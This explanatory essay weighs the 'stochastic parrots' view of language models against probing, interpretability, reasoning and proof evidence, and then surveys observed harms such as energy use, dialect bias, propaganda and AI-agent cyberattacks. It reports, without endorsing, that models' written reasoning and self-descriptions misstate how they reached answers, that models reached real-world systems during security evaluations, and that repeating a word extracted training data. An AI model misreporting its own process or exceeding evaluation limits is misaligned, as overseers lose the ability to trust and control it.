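Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of whether language models do more than recombine text. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small GPT-style network on records of Othello games. Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

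The network was trained only to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its input included neither the board nor the rules, and its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square on which players can place a disc. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. For a version trained on about 112,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17 percent.

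Memorised games cannot explain these results. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the network again. When tested on games with that opening, the network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

The researchers next looked for the board inside the network, because a low error rate does not show how the network produces its moves. At each layer, the network represents the game so far as a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a fact from such a list, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, was wrong about at least 20 percent of the squares, while a probe with one extra layer was wrong about 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent when applied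 to an untrained network, so the probe's accuracy depended on the network's training.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the linear probes' failure to the choice of labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a linear probe trained to find black discs has no fixed pattern to learn. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine" and "theirs" work well.

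A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the numbers and watched what happened to the predictions. They chose a square and repeatedly applied the update

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of numbers, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the change in every later layer, because otherwise the network partly restored the original board from the earlier moves. Suppose that a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the researchers turn the white disc black in the numbers, the move no longer traps anything in that row, and a network that relies on its record of the board should stop proposing it.

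The predictions changed as expected. Across 1,000 positions, they averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, while the network's predictions from before the change averaged 2.68. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The result for these impossible positions is the hardest to reconcile with the strong parrot hypothesis, because no training game could have shown which moves follow them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy.

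Othello is a favourable case, however, because the list of moves fixes the board completely and a simple program could compute one from the other. Ordinary text leaves most of the world unspecified. Even when sequences contain enough information, a network may not learn a complete model. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks gave excellent directions, but closing one percent of the streets cut their accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Rambachan says in Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?* that models can perform impressively "without recovering the underlying world model". Learning to predict can therefore produce an internal model of the thing described, but good predictions alone do not prove that it has.

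In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this kind of work to ordinary language in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, by training a more readable network to imitate its internal calculations. They broke the activity down into features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a place, and traced how the features influenced each other.

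In one test, the model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had to write the second. Its line ended in "rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". A system that outputs one word at a time can therefore select a later word first and then produce earlier words that fit it.

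In another test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain why replacing the Texas feature changed the answer.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their readable network approximates the real one. Haiku had further training after it learned to predict text, so its planning may not come from prediction alone. The Othello network was trained only to predict, which makes it better evidence about what prediction can do, although it handled only a toy language.

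### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar form

Altered tasks give the strong hypothesis more support, at least for older models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks, each in a common form and a rarer one. One task was addition in base nine, where columns carry at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 equals 100 rather than 89. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine, although it usually did better than chance on the altered tasks. It seems to have had some general skill at addition but also to have relied on patterns that worked only in base ten.

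In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular test into templates and changed the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores. Adding a clause that had no bearing on the answer lowered scores further. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such irrelevant clauses cut accuracy by as much as 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

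The strong hypothesis would predict the mistake of subtracting the five, since nearly every number in a school problem matters to the answer. But the drop varied so much between models that it is hard to interpret as a fixed limit of text prediction.

In June 2025, another Apple team published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. They wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, and giving them the solution method barely helped.

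Critics replied that some of the failures came from the tests. The solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, too many to fit within the models' maximum answer length. Some versions of another puzzle had no solution, because under its rules six or more pairs of travellers cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles better than those at around ten discs, where a full answer would have fitted.

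Others said that people also fail at long, tedious puzzles. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a column in Communications of the ACM, answered that human lapses are no excuse, because a machine that people trust with important work should do arithmetic reliably. That is a sensible standard for engineering, but it does not settle whether a model that makes a mistake on the 400th move was following a rule until then.

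Newer models may have overcome the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results wrong, attributed them to a training quirk in obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no scores and said it would be interesting to revisit the tests. Even sceptical researchers told the magazine that failures, especially those of smaller open models, may not carry over to the latest systems. The results from 2023 to 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what models cannot do in late 2026. Success on the same puzzles would not be conclusive either, because developers may since have trained their models on similar ones.

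Models can also reach correct answers through shortcuts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who did not work on the parrot paper, found that reasoning models could do well on analogy-like visual puzzles by using surface features. She wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them on problems where the answer is hard to check.

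Several experiments suggest that the intermediate text a model writes before its answer is not a reliable account of how it reached that answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in open reasoning models had almost no effect on the answer. Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one.

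These findings weaken one argument against the parrot metaphor. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that the metaphor suited models trained only to predict text, but say it does not suit reasoning models, because these use their own output to test ideas and correct mistakes. If dots can sometimes replace the written steps, the model may not be carrying out the reasoning those steps describe. Kempt and Lavie have firmer support in a mathematical result they cite, which established that networks of this type can solve more kinds of problems when they write intermediate text than when they must answer in a single step. The extra text gives the network more computation, whether or not it accurately records the method.

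### Languages invented for the test

A tester can invent a task whose correct answers would look wrong in ordinary text, instead of altering an old problem. Zimmerman and colleagues described fictional languages to models in plain English and asked them to write or translate, without giving examples of the desired output. The five models were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with its thinking mode on, and Qwen with it off. Each model produced 50 separate outputs for each rule.

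One group of tests used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and QJ. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then for an English story after mentioning a language built from these pairs, and then for a story in that language. If models merely echo the prompt, the pairs should be about equally common in the last two stories. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2 percent of all letter pairs when the researchers only mentioned the language and 57 percent when they asked for a story in it. In every model, seeing the pairs slightly increased their use, but much less than the instruction to use them did.

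Another group asked language models to include a second, irrelevant verb in every clause and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the researchers added that the extra verb should feel random, all five models produced verbs less related in meaning to the main one. Verbs that appear together in English text tend to be related, so the models departed from a familiar pattern because of what the instruction said.

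The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation. The prompt mostly spelled out the digits as words, so the model could not copy the answer from it. Zero serves as the space between words and a dash ends each sentence. Some symbols have more than one job. Five marks both female gender and the past tense, while possession takes a four after a pronoun and a six after any other word. The first sentence works out as follows:

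| English | Parts | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| her | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive (4) | 354 |
| mother's | parent (7), female (5), possessive (6) | 756 |
| cat | cat (8) | 8 |
| was happy | to be (9), past (5), positive feeling (!) | 95! |

Joining the parts with zeros and adding the dash gives 354075608095!-. In the second sentence, "his" is 34, "cat's" is 86, "father" is 7 and "was sad" is 95#, which gives 3408607095#-. The whole answer has 26 characters drawn from 13 possible symbols, so a random guess would be right about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

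Qwen with thinking switched on sometimes matched an answer key exactly. Its median similarity to the key on this task was 0.65, where 1 means the two texts share the same short character sequences in the same proportions. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. The models did better on a translation task that used letters, in which the source language marked the past tense with "-qw" and the target language used the same ending for the future. A model that copied the endings would therefore get every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, which is a weak test, but some also produced exact matches.

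The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, in an embroidery manual and a forum discussion of email links. They then tried to predict the translations with a counting model, which finds the longest stretch of matching text in a collection and looks up what came next. In 12 attempts, it predicted part of the correct continuation only once. This is close to a direct test of the strong hypothesis, because the counting model uses only information about which symbols followed which.

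Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown only that meaning-based abstraction can happen, which they distinguish from reasoning and human-like understanding. They judged only the outputs, so they cannot say what happens inside the models. They also cannot tell whether a model that failed had missed the rule or just could not produce the unfamiliar text. They tested few models and expect that very different prompts would change the results. They cannot fully rule out that the commercial models had encountered the rules during pilot tests. A copying mistake also left one rule with two prompt wordings instead of the intended three.

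The results are weaker evidence about text prediction alone than about language models in general. Llama was the only model without later training to follow instructions, and it produced the weakest evidence. Its use of rare letter pairs did not differ reliably between prompts with an instruction to use them and prompts that only mentioned them. It did respond to the instruction about random verbs, and it beat random strings on the easier translation. The exact matches, which are much harder to explain away, came from models with additional training.

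Zimmerman rejects the strong hypothesis but agrees with Gebru and Bender that some of the publicity around AI serves political and financial interests at other people's expense. Someone can therefore reject the claim about how models work without siding with the industry in the wider dispute.

### Verbatim memorisation

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, some of which contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually began to output training text, and they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

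Language models can memorise famous books almost in full. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, meaning that for those passages it had at least an even chance of continuing an excerpt correctly for the next 50 tokens (words or word fragments). Even odds over 50 tokens require an average probability of about 98.6 percent for each correct token, which the model could hardly reach without having stored the text.

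But a model cannot store all its training text in this way. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 tokens per parameter. Text that appears many times in the training data is much more likely to be stored word for word than text that appears once. To predict the rest, the network has to learn regularities shared by many passages, and the Othello experiment shows that this can include keeping a record of the situation the text describes.

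In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends asking whether a particular output is a near-verbatim copy. Treating everything a model writes as copied text overlooks recombination and can distract from what Lin considers more common failures, such as paraphrasing without credit or borrowing the structure of someone else's argument. Memorisation is a good reason to distrust a high score on a published test, because the answers may be in the training data, but it does not explain a correct answer that nobody had written down before.

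### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics provide such answers, and other people or programs can check them without being swayed by fluent writing. A particularly clear case is the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis said that even the best method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), the proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, and researchers posted simpler proofs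 within days.

Many results in computer science had assumed the exponential time hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so the training text favoured the wrong conclusion, and a system guided only by which statements usually occur together would have tended to repeat it. Anthropic's separate refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), gave an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 when Anthropic's models helped to prove it in November, so the training text contained no accepted proof to repeat.

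A new proof may still reuse old methods, as human proofs do. Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text makes the model more likely to produce useful fragments of reasoning, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Training against automatic checks then teaches the model which combinations tend to work. Kambhampati does not deny the results, and he presents the idea as a working hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the experiments with meaningless intermediate steps, but it is a far weaker claim than that word co-occurrence explains everything. For an unsolved problem, a model can retrieve only methods and partial arguments, and it still has to combine them in a way that nobody has before.

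How much the proofs show about the language model depends on the rest of the system. If a model got each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be correct throughout. A system that combines the same model with a checker that rejects bad steps as they appear can regularly finish proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean as such a checker. DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also rediscovered or improved solutions to 67 problems with a system in which a language model proposed programs and an automatic evaluator scored them.

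OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem in May 2026 is better evidence about a model working alone. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model solved it in a single attempt. When the magazine asked whether Lean or another outside method had helped, Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a person would and that people do not use Lean when they reason. He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought. The company had instead published a summary that two experts rewrote with another model's help, so readers can check the proof but not how the model found it.

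The new proofs refute the claim that a language model can only rearrange what people have already written, because the systems that produced them still generate their answers one token at a time. The proofs cannot show that training on text prediction alone would have been enough, because companies keep the inner workings of their leading models secret and the known methods for training reasoning models reward correct answers as well as likely text.

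### Understanding as Bender defines it

Bender and Koller defined understanding as getting from an expression to what a speaker wants to convey with it. The Othello network's record of the board does not show understanding in this sense, because no speaker is using the list of moves to tell the network anything. A correct proof does not settle the matter either, because Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not whether the system that wrote the proof understood what a mathematician meant by the question.

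The invented languages come closer, because the rules were written in English and the models had to act on them. In Searle's thought experiment, the person in the room can follow the rulebook because it is in a language he already understands. A model that turns "Her mother's cat was happy" into the right digits has no such separate language to rely on. People would normally say that a listener who did the same had understood. But Bender and Koller had already accepted that a system might translate accurately without understanding, so another accurate translation cannot refute them.

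However, experiments can refute the strong hypothesis, because it claims to explain the models' behaviour. It cannot explain the Othello network's predictions on impossible boards, the exact translations into an unfamiliar code or the new proofs. The altered-task failures and the memorised books support the weaker claim that familiar wording strongly influences what models write and sometimes overrides the instruction.

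Testing for understanding in Bender's sense would require a different experiment. Researchers could look inside a model for a representation of what a speaker wants, change that representation without changing the speaker's words, and see whether the reply changes to match. A positive result would still leave other questions open, such as whether the model has any experience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging each such capacity separately, because conversing well can make people more willing to believe a machine has a mind without showing that it has one.

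## Harms and incidents observed in deployed systems

The harms that Bender and colleagues forecast in 2021 can occur whether or not a language model understands what it writes. There is now some evidence for each forecast, but its quality varies. Electricity use is fairly easy to measure. Harm from bias is harder to establish. Researchers can show that a model rates one dialect below another, but this does not show that anyone was denied a job as a result. A rejected applicant can sue without knowing what the software did.

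### Energy

Bender and colleagues mostly discussed the emissions from training single models, though they suspected that running a widely used model might eventually produce far more. The best totals since then come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 by 2030. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand grew that year by 17 percent at data centres overall and by 50 percent at those built for AI, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent.

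These growth rates start from a small base. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7 percent. They accounted for roughly 70 of the 830 terawatt-hours added that year, or one-twelfth. The main sources of growth were industry, household appliances and commercial buildings, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

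Jeff Dean had complained that the paper ignored research on more efficient models, and efficiency did improve. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. It also estimates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple text query to a model would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people also began to generate video and use agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. These uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and total consumption kept rising.

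The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation. At the 5 tonnes a year that Bender and colleagues gave for an average person, this equals the emissions of 70 million people. Their forecast of growing environmental harm has held up. Their main complaint, that the people harmed are not the ones who benefit, is harder to check against global totals. Even the effect on electricity bills varies by region. The IEA says that data centres can raise prices where a region has to build new power stations and lines for them, and lower prices where it has spare capacity.

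### Bias

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the writers (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The models linked the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

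When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback had hidden the prejudice without removing it. They also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Newer models show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts that differed only in dialect. On average, they judged the texts in African American dialect professional 77 percentage points less often, and the writers hireable about 31 points less often. All 19 models leaned the same way on both questions.

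Törnberg ran a second experiment with names instead of dialect. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Eighteen models still rated people with Black names lower on self-discipline, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a résumé is a well-known test, while a penalty for dialect is harder to spot.

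A model's dialect bias also depends on how it is used. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in each of two dialects, on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects widened when a model was given both tweets at once, which is closer to how an employer ranks candidates. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened it further, which conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models show less bias when race is explicit. Extra training to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared two.

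In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, and almost none from users who wrote in dialect. The dialect users received more direct answers but also more negative ones about politics and religion. The prompts used deliberately heavy dialect ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so the result is better evidence about how models react to strong cues than about how they treat real speakers.

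*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) shows most clearly why a single score misleads. One model scored 0.16 for stereotyping when asked whether statements were plausible and 0.87 when completing sentences. An average would make it look moderately biased, although it was strongly biased at one task and not at the other. The forecast that models would absorb prejudice from their training text was right, and later training has changed where the prejudice appears more than whether it exists. But these were all tests of models, and none followed a real applicant through a decision.

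### Training data

Bender and colleagues warned that developers would build datasets too large to document. Other researchers had been able to examine GPT-2's training text, so the paper could report that it included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. Researchers could not inspect GPT-3's training data in the same way. Disclosure has since become rarer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the weakest areas. Changes in the criteria and in the list of companies may explain part of the fall.

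Researchers have confirmed the specific warning about filters in datasets they can still examine. Haq and Saldías cite a study by Deas and colleagues, who found that automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. Another study they cite found that reward models often score standard English higher than the dialect. These findings suggest how the bias in Törnberg's results might arise, but nobody outside the companies can trace it through GPT-5 without documentation of what OpenAI trained it on.

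### People misled by chatbots or attached to them

Lawyers' court filings provide some of the best evidence that fluent text deceives people who ought to know better. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, such as citations of nonexistent cases. The list had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. Each entry documents an error, with a date and a judge's finding, but the list omits invented citations that no one noticed.

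Harm from emotional attachment to chatbots is harder to establish. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in "Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations" that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own classification of conversations and does not show whether the chatbot harmed these people, some of whom may already have been lonely.

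"How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial could not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Individual cases can be far more serious than averages suggest. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility.

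Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, expects the same misplaced trust to extend to software that models write. In a hypothetical example, a household finance program works for the single man who asked for it but causes overdraft fees when a single mother uses it. People can test code more easily than they can test a comforting remark.

### Propaganda

The 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper gave the example of extremists using generated text to fill a forum with imaginary sympathisers. The best measured case since then is a website linked to a Russian influence campaign, which began using OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023 to rewrite articles from other outlets. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues report in "Generative propaganda" (2025) that the site then published more articles on a wider range of topics, and that readers in a survey experiment found them no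 less persuasive than the earlier ones.

This confirms the forecast about cost, since a small team could produce more propaganda without lowering its quality. The evidence does not show that the site changed anyone's vote, and a survey that shows people an article cannot measure how many would have found it on their own.

### The workers who label data

Bender now regards data workers as the main omission of the 2021 paper, and listed the problems these workers face in slides for a talk (Bender, 2024). Companies often pay crowdworkers unfairly and sometimes withhold their pay. Subcontractors recruit in countries with economic crises, and people who moderate disturbing material often get too little psychological support. Some workers are prisoners or minors.

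The best-known case became public in January 2023, when *Time* published "OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic". The workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a program to recognise such text. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid the outsourcing firm $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. An investigation of one firm cannot show how common such pay is, but it does show a conflict that is missing from the 2021 paper. OpenAI wanted the labels to reduce the abusive output that Bender and colleagues had warned about, but protecting users in this way exposed the workers to abusive material.

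### Cyberattacks and precursors of catastrophe

In 2021, attacks by autonomous software agents were among the speculative harms in the dispute, but by late 2026 they were happening. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

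*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes attackers who let AI agents run software built for authorised security tests. The agents tried known weaknesses on one internet-facing system after another, much faster than a person could. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, scale and cost of attacks had changed, which fits the view in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want.

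Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws software makers were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the later statement, which dates the rise from September. The most likely explanation is a delay in reporting, because organisations have to discover and investigate an attack before they can report it.

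Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the total does not show how many would have happened without it.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...", December 2026). A month earlier, in the headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC had forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning does not mean that the worst of that forecast has come true, because attackers can target a power company without cutting off anyone's electricity.

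Nobody has documented a catastrophe caused by AI, but there have been precursors, events in which one step on a possible path to catastrophe has taken place. In a cyberattack, for example, an agent might break into a network, take control of physical equipment, and cause damage that engineers cannot repair in time. The first of these steps now happens regularly. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that developers have disclosed a different kind of precursor, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations.

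A precursor is a good reason to raise a risk estimate, but how far to raise it depends on how hard the remaining steps are. Frequent break-ins are a serious warning if breaking in was the hard part, but only expensive crime if the later steps are nearly impossible. The published reports of the autumn attacks give much more detail on how the agents got in than on what they could have done next.

### How cases enter the record

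The AI Incident Database, a public collection opened in 2020, relies mainly on news stories. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm from AI, wider use of it, or more attention from journalists. The database is likely to include newsworthy events, such as a fake video of a politician. But people who never learn that software rejected their application cannot report it, and no single moment of energy use would count as an incident.

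Editors of AI incident databases must also decide which harms AI caused. *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses Kevin Baker's essay about Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and an American attack that killed almost 200 people, including more than 120 children at an Iranian school. Journalists asked whether Anthropic's model Claude was to blame. Baker objected that calling the deaths an "AI error" made them sound preventable with better software. Whether the attack belongs in an incident database depends on how much the software influenced the choice of target, which outsiders can seldom find out.

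Auditors do not have to wait for a victim to come forward, but they find only what they test for. An auditor who checked only how Törnberg's 19 models rated Black names for hireability would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. Bender and colleagues pointed out that an auditor has to decide in advance which groups might be harmed, and usually starts from the categories in American law. The measuring tools can also be biased. A widely used program for detecting toxic text gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned a marginalised group.

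Courts can force a company to hand over evidence, which auditors and journalists cannot, but the largest American case on AI hiring has yet to establish the basic facts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that the company's screening software discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing there was no evidence its AI had scored its members.

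Workday also described itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features in dispute, trained them on different data, and left each employer to switch them on and configure them. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge had earlier let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. Fifteen thousand people joined the case. The software may have harmed no one, or far more people than that, since the proposed classes cover millions of applicants.

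Companies know much more about their products than any outsider, but they choose what to disclose. OpenAI could estimate emotional attachment among its users because it can analyse their conversations, but other researchers cannot easily check the result. The public knows about agents that reached real systems mainly because developers reported these incidents. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may appear more dangerous than one that does not look. The IEA has to estimate much of technology companies' energy use from outside, and wants them to disclose it more systematically.

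### Why counts cannot rank the risks

Even a perfect database could not show whether a frequent small harm matters more than a rare large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biased software wrongly rejects 100,000 job applicants a year and each loses $2,000, an expected loss of $200 million a year. Suppose also that an AI-assisted attack on a national power grid would cost $100 billion. If the chance of such an attack in any year is p, the expected loss is p × $100 billion a year.

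| Invented yearly chance of a grid attack | Expected loss per year | Chance of seeing no attack in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent | $50 million | 99.8 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $500 million | 97.5 percent |
| 5 percent | $5 billion | 77.4 percent |

The last column assumes that the years are independent, so the chance of no attack in five years is (1 − p)⁵. After five years, the perfect database would list 500,000 rejected applicants and very probably no grid attack, whichever row is true. Yet the expected loss from a grid attack is smaller than the loss from the rejections in the top row, and 25 times as large in the bottom row. The expected losses are equal when p is 0.2 percent, and five years without an attack would barely help distinguish 0.2 percent from 0.05 or 0.5 percent.

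The estimate of p has to come from other evidence, such as precursors, tests of what agents can do and engineers' knowledge of the grid. This evidence leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and someone who already considers one risk more important can pick a value of p that supports that view. Expected loss also leaves out who bears the harm. If the rejected applicants mostly belong to groups that employers have long excluded, many people would consider $200 million of losses among them worse than the same sum spread across all electricity customers. Extinction has no repair cost, so the calculation can't be applied to the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

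### Do "present" and "speculative" still sort the risks?

The distinction between present harms and future risks worked reasonably well in 2021, when biased software was in use but autonomous hacking agents were not. Now a single risk can have both observed and predicted parts. Data centres' electricity use has been observed for 2025 and projected for 2030. Researchers have measured how models rate African American English, but nobody knows how many people lost jobs because of such ratings. AI agents break into networks, but a long blackout caused by one is still a forecast.

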